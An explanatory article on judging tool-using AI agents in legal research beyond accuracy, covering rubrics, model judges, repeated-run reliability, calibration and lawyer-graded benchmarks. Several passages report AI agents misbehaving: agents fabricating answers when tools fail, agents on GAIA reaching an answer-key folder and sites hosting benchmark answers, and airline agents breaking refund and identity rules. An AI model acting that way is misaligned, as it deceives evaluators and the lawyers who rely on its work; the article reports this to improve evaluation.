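# Evaluating tool-using AI agents in professional work beyond accuracy benchmarks

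## Tool-using agents in professional work and what an accuracy score records

A tool-using AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that works towards a goal in several steps and uses other programs to do so. Law firms use agents to search case law and draft memos, and scientists use them to query research databases. Developers usually compare agents by accuracy, meaning how often the final answer is right. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the cited sources support the text, whether the searches behind it worked, or whether anyone can find out afterwards how the agent got to its answer, all of which matter to someone who has to sign the work.

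A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside program, together with the response. Searching a case-law database is one tool call, and opening a decision from the results is another. The trajectory, also called a transcript or a trace, is the full sequence of messages and tool calls in one run. The model writes each request, and ordinary code called the harness sends it to the tool and adds the response to the text that the model reads next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together.

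### From a question to a memo

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test from the evaluation company Vals AI, gave agents 413 questions of US law and five tools: a web search, a case-law search, a page reader, a store for documents too long to fit in the agent's context window, and a tool for submitting the answer. In one question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company under a lease that makes the payments "absolute and unconditional". The compressors fail after four months, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The agent has to determine whether the haulage company can stop paying and whether the finance company is liable for the defects.

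Claude Opus 4.8 answered the question in 38 tool calls. It first searched the web and case law to frame the issue, then read the controlling provisions and decisions through CourtListener, a database of court opinions. It then returned to individual pages and stored documents for particular passages, and submitted one answer citing eight authorities. Other models took from 19 to 174 calls on the same question. Some systems split the job between several agents. In *LawCompass* (2026), a planner agent breaks the request into subtasks, and once these are complete, a synthesis agent writes a six-section report ending with a liability disclaimer.

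Each step depends on the responses before it, so mistakes can compound, as Anthropic points out. If an early search misses the controlling case, the agent may carefully read and summarise everything it finds afterwards and still write about the wrong law.

### How a memo becomes a score

An accuracy benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by the share of final outputs that a grader marks correct. An agent that passes 177 of 413 questions scores 42.9%. Building the set is slow. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions for Drozdov and colleagues, spending about four attorney-hours on each question. They invented new fact patterns so that a model could not succeed by recalling its training data, and they fixed an "as of" date where the law might change. They kept only questions whose right answer attorneys could agree on, which makes grading possible but excludes strategy,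 negotiation and client counselling from the score.

Each question comes with a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by experts, that a grader uses to check the output. The trailer question has twelve yes-or-no criteria, each worth one to three points. Under all-pass grading, an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, while weighted grading gives partial credit. An answer that misses a single one-point criterion can score more than 90% under weighted grading and zero under all-pass grading. Claude Opus 4.8 missed one criterion on the trailer question, so its answer failed under all-pass grading.

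Rubrics can get very large. In May 2026 the legal AI company Harvey released a benchmark with more than 1,200 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*) modelled it on the way law firms assign work, with an instruction, a file of client documents, and a finished piece of work for review.

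Few organisations could pay lawyers to apply that many criteria to every new model, so a model judge usually does it. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output or trajectory. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, the judge is prompted to act as a reviewer of legal memos and score a memo 0 or 1 on each item in a numbered list of expectations. Anthropic recommends calibrating such judges against human experts, and Drozdov and colleagues did so before scoring anything. On 341 rubric items, their chosen judge agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, against a baseline of 83.4% for the attorneys themselves. This suggests that the judge is about as dependable as a lawyer at applying a rubric, but not that the rubric contains the right criteria.

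Most of these scores are based only on the final answer. Drozdov and colleagues defend this choice by correctly noting that different paths can lead to the same correct answer. A grader that required one particular path would penalize good work. But their own trailer question shows how much an answer-only grade can miss. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and wrote a legal memo that met every criterion in the rubric but cited no authority. The memo failed only because the benchmark also checks sources and rejects the whole answer if the citations do not hold up.

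### What a case citation contains

Lawyers cite statutes and earlier decisions because courts decide cases largely by reference to them, and judges have to be able to look them up. *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* (Martin, 2012) explains that a citation has to identify the document and the relevant part of it, let the reader find it, and help the reader decide whether to look it up. The *Legal Writing Manual 4th Edition*, a teaching text, gives the example Bell Atl. Corp. v. Twombly, 550 U.S. 544, 570 (2007), a Supreme Court decision on how much detail a complaint must contain.

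| Part | In the example | What a court uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | Bell Atl. Corp. v. Twombly | Confirming that the numbers lead to the right dispute |
| Volume and reporter (the published series of decisions) | 550 U.S. | Finding the volume, and seeing which court decided |
| First page | 544 | Opening the decision |
| Pincite (the exact page or paragraph) | 570 | Going straight to the passage |
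| Year | 2007 | Looking for later law that changed the rule |
| Quotation | "a claim to relief that is plausible on its face" | Comparing the words with the page |
| Proposition (the statement that the citation backs) | A complaint needs only enough facts to make the claim plausible | Deciding whether the passage supports it |

The pincite here refers to a passage 26 pages after the start of the decision. Without the pincite, a judge who doubted the quotation would have to search the decision for it.

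The court matters as much as the page because a judge must follow some authorities, called mandatory, and may choose whether to follow others, called persuasive. On state law, for example, a state's trial courts must follow that state's highest court but not courts in other states. The "U.S." reporter is the Supreme Court's, so the citation to Twombly needs no court name. For other courts, the name often goes in the parentheses, as in Salisbury University Libraries' labelled example, an appeals court decision whose citation ends "(2d Cir. 1994)".

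Lawyers also indicate how directly a source supports a point. According to the *Legal Writing Manual 4th Edition*, a citation with no introductory word means that the source states the point directly, and "See" means that the reader has to infer it. A citation with no introductory word can therefore mislead a court if the case only implies the point, even when the case is real and the page number is correct. A checker has to confirm that the source exists, that the citation identifies it correctly, that the quoted words appear in it, and that it supports the claim as directly as the citation indicates.

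### A right answer from the wrong state

The following example, including its cases and law, is invented. A lawyer in Georgia asks an agent whether a repair shop must pay for hail damage to a customer's car that it left outdoors overnight, and asks for Georgia authority. The agent queries a case-law search tool with a filter for Georgia courts. It copies the filter's name from the tool's documentation, where the name is misspelled. The tool ignores the unrecognised filter without reporting an error, searches the courts of all fifty states, and returns an ordinary page of results.

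The top result is a Kansas decision, *Dunmore v. Ellis Motors*, which holds that a shop must pay if it failed to take reasonable care. The agent reads the decision accurately, but its memo states the rule as Georgia law and cites *Dunmore* for it, with the correct page and an exact quotation. Georgia courts happen to have reached the same conclusion separately, so the memo matches the answer key and the model judge gives it a 1.

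That memo contains an unsupported citation. It cites a real Kansas case, with every number correct, as if the case settled Georgia law, which a Kansas court cannot do. The only visible sign of the error is the abbreviation "Kan." in the parentheses. A check that the link works and leads to the named case would find nothing wrong. A rubric that required a particular Georgia decision would catch the problem, and the rubrics of Drozdov and colleagues specify which authorities a correct answer must cite. How much an accuracy score records therefore depends on what the rubric's writers thought to require.

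The citation resulted from a silent failure, in which a tool call appears to succeed but returns incomplete, wrong or irrelevant information without warning. A loud failure comes with an explicit error message. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a tool can report an error by setting a flag in its response. If the search tool in this invented example had returned the error "unknown filter", the agent could have corrected the spelling and tried again. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found silent failures in 11 of 15 real public research interfaces, including ignored filters like this one, though these were mostly scientific databases, not legal ones.

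Studies define loud and silent failures differently. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls silent failures "quiet" and counts timeouts, missing tools and rejected parameter names as loud because each gives the agent an error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) applies the terms to the agent's own behaviour, so an agent fails loudly if it admits the data is unavailable and silently if it makes up an answer. Both kinds of silent failure can occur in the same run, when a tool drops part of a request without reporting an error and the agent answers confidently from what is left.

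The Georgia lawyer also cannot trace the decision chain from the memo, meaning the linked searches, sources, inferences and choices that led to it from the request. The agent may have looked for Georgia cases, found none and fallen back on Kansas. It may have misread the court's name, or it may never have searched for Georgia in particular. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the lawyer could tell them apart only if someone had kept the trajectory and compared the request with what the search returned. The conclusion was also correct by luck, because the same fault would have produced a wrong answer if the top result had come from a state with the opposite rule.

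### Why a signature needs more than an average

Legal AI has quickly become more capable and more widely used. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested commercial research tools that some vendors had advertised as free of invented citations, and found that they gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Two years later, agents were running whole research projects. Drozdov and colleagues tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026. With tools, the best model was fully correct on 42.9% of questions and earned about 85% of the available partial credit. Without tools, it was fully correct on 8.7%. Surveys collected in *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) put the share of legal professionals using generative AI at 14% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, and organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026.

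Professional rules make people responsible for each individual document. In New York, a model rule that judges have been able to adopt since June 2026 requires anyone who uses AI in a filing to review it carefully and independently confirm that it contains no fabricated cases. Signing the filing certifies that this review took place, and courts may impose sanctions if it did not. A high average score over 413 questions does not satisfy the duty to review a particular brief. Grange's *How law firms can truly know if AI works* quotes a lawyer who says that even with a 99% accurate system, every answer needs checking because "I don't know which will be the 1%".

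Average scores are still useful. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, lets lawyers verify less when prior testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, and a good benchmark score on closely similar work could form part of that basis. Williams argues that lawyers also need to know, for each kind of task, how severe a tool's failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. A fabricated case is fairly easy to catch with a database search, but a missing case is much harder because nothing in the document points to it. The only sure way to find it is to redo the research. The invented memo has this fault too, since it leaves out the Georgia decisions. One New York judge has complained of the same fault in real AI-generated filings, calling it "jurisdictional slippage".

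Researchers have tried to address these gaps in several ways. Some run the same agent on the same task repeatedly to see whether a success was luck, and others have lawyers, doctors or accountants grade finished work. Experimenters plant a known number of false citations in a document and count how many a checker finds. They also break tools on purpose to see how an agent reacts, but only an audit of live tools can show how often such faults occur outside the laboratory. Investigators can use run records to reconstruct a chain of decisions, as far as the records go. Studies of human reviewers measure how much a professional's check catches. Court rulings document errors that nobody caught before filing, but they cannot give a failure rate because nobody counts the filings in which errors went unnoticed.

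## What repeated runs show that a single score hides

An agent given the same question twice may run different searches and reach different answers. Language models usually generate each word partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, rounding differences on a busy server can change the output, and web pages and databases change between runs. A single run per task therefore may not show what the agent usually does.

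### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. If an agent solves a task with probability p and the runs are independent, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and every time with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and five runs, those probabilities are 99.97% and 33%. More runs can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

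Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic tests on five attempts and keep one that works. A lawyer has no such test for a memo and would have to check all five to find a good one, so pass^k is closer to what the lawyer needs to know.

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, brought this kind of scoring to τ-bench in June 2024. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes the customer's bookings or orders. Early agents using models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the tasks, and only about 25% when they had to solve each task eight times in a row.

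The gap can still be wide with newer models. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, a computer-operating agent running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. On the roughly 42% in between, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a single run would have recorded a pass or a fail partly by luck. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a smaller gap. GPT-5.5, the best of 18 models, solved 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs and about 60% under the most generous scoring, which suggests that it mostly failed on tasks it could not do at all. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has some interest in finding such weaknesses.

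### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose a law firm tests two agents repeatedly on the same 100 tasks, and both average 90% accuracy. Agent A fails the same ten tasks in every run, while Agent B fails each task in 10% of its runs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure agents' outcome consistency. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. If an airline agent approves a refund in three of five runs and denies it in the other two, it scores only 0.04 on that task.

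| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Solved at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |
| Solved in all five runs (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| Long-run outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Agent B looks better on pass@5 but much worse in the last two rows. The 0.64 is its long-run consistency. In a test with only five runs per task, agent B would solve many tasks all five times by chance, and its measured consistency would average about 0.71. Five-run tests therefore make inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

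The firm could supervise agent A more easily. If the ten failures all involve recently amended statutes, for example, the firm can send such questions to a lawyer and check the other memos more lightly. With agent B, no kind of question is safer than any other, so a lawyer has to check every memo with equal care. Agent A's advantage depends on its failures having something recognisable in common, because new questions will differ from those in the test. If the failures have nothing in common, the firm knows only that about one new memo in ten will be wrong, as with agent B.

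Agent B's errors are easier to correct by running it repeatedly. If they are independent, a majority vote over five runs would be right about 99% of the time, whereas agent A would give the same wrong answer five times. Voting suits yes-or-no questions, but it is much harder to apply to five long memos that use different reasoning and cite different authorities.

### Measuring the path, the conditions and the confidence

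Two runs can both succeed but take different paths. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with two kinds of trajectory consistency. Distributional consistency compares how often each type of action occurs, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of proportions. Sequential consistency compares the order of actions. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1.

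Suppose an agent's actions in one run are search, read, search, read, submit, and in another are search, search, read, read, submit. The runs' distributional consistency is 1.0 because they contain the same actions, but their sequential consistency is 0.6 because the order differs. According to the *Methodology* page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), these scores compare successful runs only. A stable order makes an agent's work easier to audit, but an agent that can change its plan may cope better when a search fails. Resource consistency similarly measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs.

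A robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The changes can be reworded instructions, tool faults or different data formats. If rewording the instructions cuts accuracy from 80% to 72%, prompt robustness is 0.90. An agent that solves 20% of tasks in both conditions scores 1.0, so the ratio is useful only alongside accuracy.

Predictability scores compare an agent's confidence with its results. After each task, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They use three measures:

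- **Calibration** is how closely confidence matches success rates. The researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1.
- **Discrimination**, or AUROC, is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.
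- **The Brier score** combines the two. In the form that Rabanser and colleagues use, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. Suppose agents C and D each get 90 out of 100 answers right. Agent C is 90% confident in every answer, while agent D is 95% confident in its right answers and 20% confident in its wrong ones.

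| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.0 | 0.935 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.91 | 0.994 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but a lawyer can't use its confidence to decide which memos to check first. Agent D is less well calibrated, yet the lawyer could find all ten of its errors by checking its ten least confident answers.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

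Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short answer. The second is a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, where the agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state.

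The team ran each task five times and turned off random word choice where the model allowed it. They also used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, imitating hurried users who make typos and use abbreviations. In other runs, they changed date formats and renamed the tools' parameters, or injected faults into 20% of tool calls.

On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when faults were injected. But the test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives anything. Most retries succeed, so only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. The test also largely leaves out silent failures, because nine in ten injected faults were explicit errors such as timeouts.

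Rewording requests caused more trouble, with prompt robustness on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. At 0.66, an agent loses about a third of its accuracy when a user asks for the same thing in different words. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to only a few valid tool calls however the customer words it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search. Legal research is closer to GAIA, since a lawyer's choice of words can change which cases the agent looks for.

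Outcome consistency, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton HAL's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Distributional consistency was 0.77 to 0.90 and sequential consistency 0.58 to 0.78, so agents tended to repeat the same kinds of action in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Outcome consistency figures in the paper's preprint are lower because its formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results, a mistake the team corrected after readers spotted it.

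Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA solved 79.2% of the questions and had a calibration score of 0.79, but its AUROC was only 0.57, which means its confidence distinguished its failures from its successes barely better than chance. Another agent solved only 33.2% but had an AUROC of 0.80. A lawyer who used confidence to decide what to check would get more help from the weaker agent, but would have far more errors to find.

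### When the answer key is wrong

The team used 26 airline tasks because 24 of the original 50 had faults. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version lists answer keys with the wrong passenger details, keys that require cancellations the airline's policy forbids, and tasks with dates in the past.

These faults made agents look worse and more overconfident than they were. When an agent is confident in a correct answer but the answer key is wrong, the grader records a confident mistake. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 51.6% for accuracy and 0.68 for calibration on all 50 tasks. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports scores of 67.7% and 0.81 on the 26 sound tasks.

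Repeated runs do not expose errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, an agent that gives the same correct answer five times fails all five runs, and its outcome consistency for that task is still 1.0. The same problem can arise in legal benchmarks when a rubric contains an error or attorneys disagree about whether an answer meets it.

The GAIA tests had the opposite fault, because agents could find the answers. The team discovered that agents had access to a folder containing the answer key and that some went straight to websites hosting the benchmark's answers. A copied answer is correct, and probably correct on every run, so these leaks could raise both accuracy and consistency. The team blocked access to both sources for the final version of the paper.

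### Whether capable agents become reliable anyway

Reliability needs to be measured separately while agents still fail, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. One objection is that reliability will follow from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with 100% accuracy, which would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming complete confidence. But they argue that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

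The objection holds only when failures are already very rare, because high accuracy does not guarantee consistent results until then. When accuracy a is above 50%, long-run outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², and agent B is exactly at that minimum. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

The dashboard partly supports the objection. The four most accurate agents, at 74.6% to 80.0%, have outcome consistency of 0.81 to 0.87, and all the others have 0.80 or less. Among the rest, higher accuracy doesn't reliably come with higher consistency. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has a consistency of 0.80, largely because it fails the same tasks every time, while GPT-5.5, at 71.1% accuracy, has a consistency of 0.71.

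Results for three models on the cleaned airline tasks show which qualities improved with accuracy. They come from Princeton HAL's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
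| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, and calibration and discrimination rose substantially, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.03. That rise could easily be noise, because with 26 tasks, the score would move by about 0.04 if one task went from always solved to solved about half the time. GPT-5.5's consistency also depends heavily on the type of work. On Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for the model, its overall consistency score, which includes paths and costs, is 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

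Rabanser and colleagues conclude more broadly that 24 months of fast progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score, the average of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores, is weaker evidence for this than the separate measures. Robustness is between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. The Brier score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises when it solves more tasks. The lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA is better evidence that some parts of reliability do not improve automatically as agents become more capable.

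Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a reason to doubt the objection even at 100% accuracy. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is unsound, and they count a system as successful if it detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. By that standard, the invented Georgia memo is a reliability failure, even though the model judge passed it.

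In its newest results, Princeton HAL reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. In late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker was Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, and the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. Stronger models released since then may have narrowed the gap between accuracy and reliability.

### Why safety stays out of the average

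Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm this could do. On the airline tasks, the rules include checking a customer's identity and refunding the right amount. A model judge reads each trajectory and rates any violations. The worst violation in each run counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity.

The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity when one occurs. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its airline runs, with an average severity of 0.60, so its score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or about 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

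The researchers leave the safety score out of the overall average because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well in 99% of runs and causes a catastrophe in 1% has a safety score of 0.99, which would raise most agents' averages. The researchers recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard limit on using the agent, whatever its other scores.

Reporting safety separately does not fully solve the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs also scores 0.99, since 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. A law firm would hardly treat four misfiled documents as equal to one disclosure of a client's secrets, so it needs to see frequency and severity separately. Five runs of 26 tasks are also too few to measure a one-in-a-hundred failure well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a stricter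 approach, which is to keep all the reliability measures separate and set minimum acceptable results before testing starts, so that a good score on one measure cannot make up for a bad score on another.

### How far the results apply to legal work

Neither benchmark contains legal research. GAIA's short answers and τ-bench's database entries are easy to mark consistently. Two legal memos can use different words and authorities and both be right, so a repeated-run test in law needs a grader to judge each memo. If the grader marks the same memo differently the second time, the agent will appear less consistent than it is.

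The team also used only one harness for each benchmark, and the harness can matter as much as the model. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.3% with HAL Generalist Agent, 42.2% with CORE-Agent and 77.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Princeton HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes part of that gap to corrected grading errors, but also credits Claude Code with a drastic improvement. The GAIA reliability tests used HAL Generalist Agent, the lowest-scoring of these three harnesses, so the same models might be more or less reliable in a commercial legal product.

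Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that turning off random word choice may also have made some agents look steadier than they would be in normal use. A firm can avoid some of these limits by running its own typical questions several times through the product it intends to use. Pan and colleagues add that such results apply only to the exact system tested. If the vendor changes the model, the instructions or a search tool, the firm has to repeat the affected tests.

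## Tests graded by lawyers and other professionals

A program can check whether an agent changed an airline booking correctly, but judging a legal memo requires knowledge of the law. Several companies have therefore built tests based on law firms' work, with lawyers writing the marking criteria and sometimes doing the marking. These tests can catch a memo that reads well but leaves out an important risk. However, the scores depend heavily on how the marker combines the criteria. Most of the companies behind the tests also sell legal AI or have customers who do.

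### Turning legal work into a test

Harvey built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from matters that practising lawyers had handled, breaking them into the jobs a partner would give a junior lawyer. In one task that Grupen and colleagues describe, a buyer plans to acquire a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the clauses in the company's contracts that take effect if the company changes hands, known as change-of-control provisions, and write the deal team and the board a memo on the risks. LAB's instructions average only fifty words, and the folder for this task mixes eight important contracts with files that may be irrelevant, so the agent has to work out what to read.

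The rubric for this task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the files. Each issue has four to nine criteria, which cover its facts, severity, cost and recommended response. To meet one criterion, the memo must mention that an exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive after a sale. Another requires the agent to add up the financial exposure across all the contracts.

Because the authors know what is in the folder, a grader can see what the memo left out. Filevine, a legal software company, gives the example of a lawyer who asks for all the medical treatments in a case. A list of eight treatments, all correctly named and cited, looks excellent until someone reads the whole file and finds ten. Even then, experts may disagree about what counts as a treatment.

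Legal research questions are harder to control because test writers do not decide what the law contains. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith contributed 200 questions, with ideal answers and expected sources, to Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an October 2025 study of legal research products. Some questions had an almost unlimited number of possible sources, so Vals AI let graders depart from the reference answer when a response was correct and more complete.

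### How graders mark the work

In the *VLAIR* study, lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people marked each answer, the organisers averaged their marks, and a third person checked every zero. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%, so a correct, well-presented answer that cites nothing can earn 60%. In its own test, the Australian law firm Allens (2025) gave up to five points for substance, three for citations and two for clarity, so an answer without citations could earn seven out of ten.

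Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. The three legal AI products and ChatGPT averaged between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers averaged 69%. The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products but more answers with only partial credit. Vals AI believes the lawyers' shorter answers left out elements in the reference answers. Part of the gap may therefore come from the marking, and a busy client might have preferred the shorter answers.

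Most of the larger tests use models as judges instead of people. Harvey's protocol for LAB uses two judges. Vals AI follows it in *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, its version of LAB with 120 private tasks, using one judge from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Having judges from different companies reduces the risk of bias towards one company's models. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced another outside version of LAB, with a single judge from Google that Artificial Analysis had checked against a panel of other models. Agreement with other models is weaker evidence than agreement with lawyers, because models may make the same mistakes.

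Lawyers do not always agree with each other, and Drozdov and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority slightly more often than individual attorneys did. But a single agreement rate does not show whether a judge tends to be too strict or too lenient, which matters a great deal when a memo can fail because of one criterion.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing grading

Suppose a rubric for grading memos has ten criteria, and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score under partial credit is 90%, but only 35% of its memos (0.9¹⁰) meet all ten criteria. With 60 criteria, only 0.2% would meet them all. For half of its memos to meet all 60, the agent would have to meet each criterion 98.9% of the time.

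Actual results show the same gap. The table gives the leading model's scores on three tests, and the last column shows how many tasks it would have passed if its misses had been independent. The first row comes from the August 2026 results that Drozdov and colleagues published for their 208 private test questions. The other two rows come from the outside versions of LAB, and the estimates for those rows assume that the private tasks have about 60 criteria each, like the public ones.

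| Test and leading model | Average criteria per task | Partial credit | Fully correct | Fully correct if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench, August 2026 (Claude Opus 5) | 9.35 | 90.6% | 55.3% | 40% |
| LAB run by Artificial Analysis, July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | about 60 | 93.6% | 14.2% | 2% |
| LAB run by Vals AI, November 2026 (Gemini 4 Argon) | about 60 | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% |

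The models passed more tasks than they would have if misses were independent across criteria. Misses are probably concentrated in the hardest tasks, which leaves more of the other tasks with none, and tasks with short rubrics are easier to pass. All-or-nothing scores from different tests are not comparable. In the table, Gemini 4 Argon met a larger share of its criteria than Claude Opus 5 did but passed half as large a share of its tasks, largely because LAB's rubrics are about six times as long.

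Grupen and colleagues defend all-or-nothing grading by arguing that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. Drozdov and colleagues add that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because readers may think it is sound. Both arguments are strong when a client will act on the document as it stands.

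All-or-nothing pass rates are less informative when a lawyer will revise the document before it is used. On LAB, Gemini 4 Argon missed roughly three of 60 criteria in each task it failed, and a draft like that could still save a lawyer hours. However, the lawyer doesn't know which three are missing, and the pass rate doesn't show how much they matter. LAB's criteria include formatting choices as well as dollar amounts and legal conclusions, and missing any one of them fails the task.

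All-or-nothing grading also magnifies mistakes in the test. If a judge wrongly fails just 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, a perfect memo with 60 criteria passes only 55% of the time. Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private LAB tasks because no agent could meet them. One such criterion makes its task impossible to pass, so up to 14% of the 120 tasks may have been impossible. Some tasks also required the agent to mark up a document, but a bug kept the judges from seeing tracked changes in submitted Word files until Vals AI fixed it.

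A buyer needs both the partial-credit score, which shows roughly how much work remains on a typical draft, and the pass rate, which shows how often a draft needs no further work. The buyer also needs a list of the criteria that the agent failed.

### The 2024 audit and later tests of commercial products

Magesh and Surani's 2024 Stanford University audit remains the best-known outside test of commercial legal research tools. They preregistered the study, committing to a method before collecting results, and tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a database and the model then writes its answer from the results. Casetext had spoken of "eliminating" hallucinations (false or invented statements), and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

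The audited tools' error rates of 17% to 33% cover wrong answers and misused sources as well as invented cases. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) calls this range the rate of "fabricated citations", which is too narrow and makes the tools look more prone to inventing cases than the audit showed. Williams also notes that the audit was limited to a snapshot of a few products on one set of questions and did not break down the results by jurisdiction or document type.

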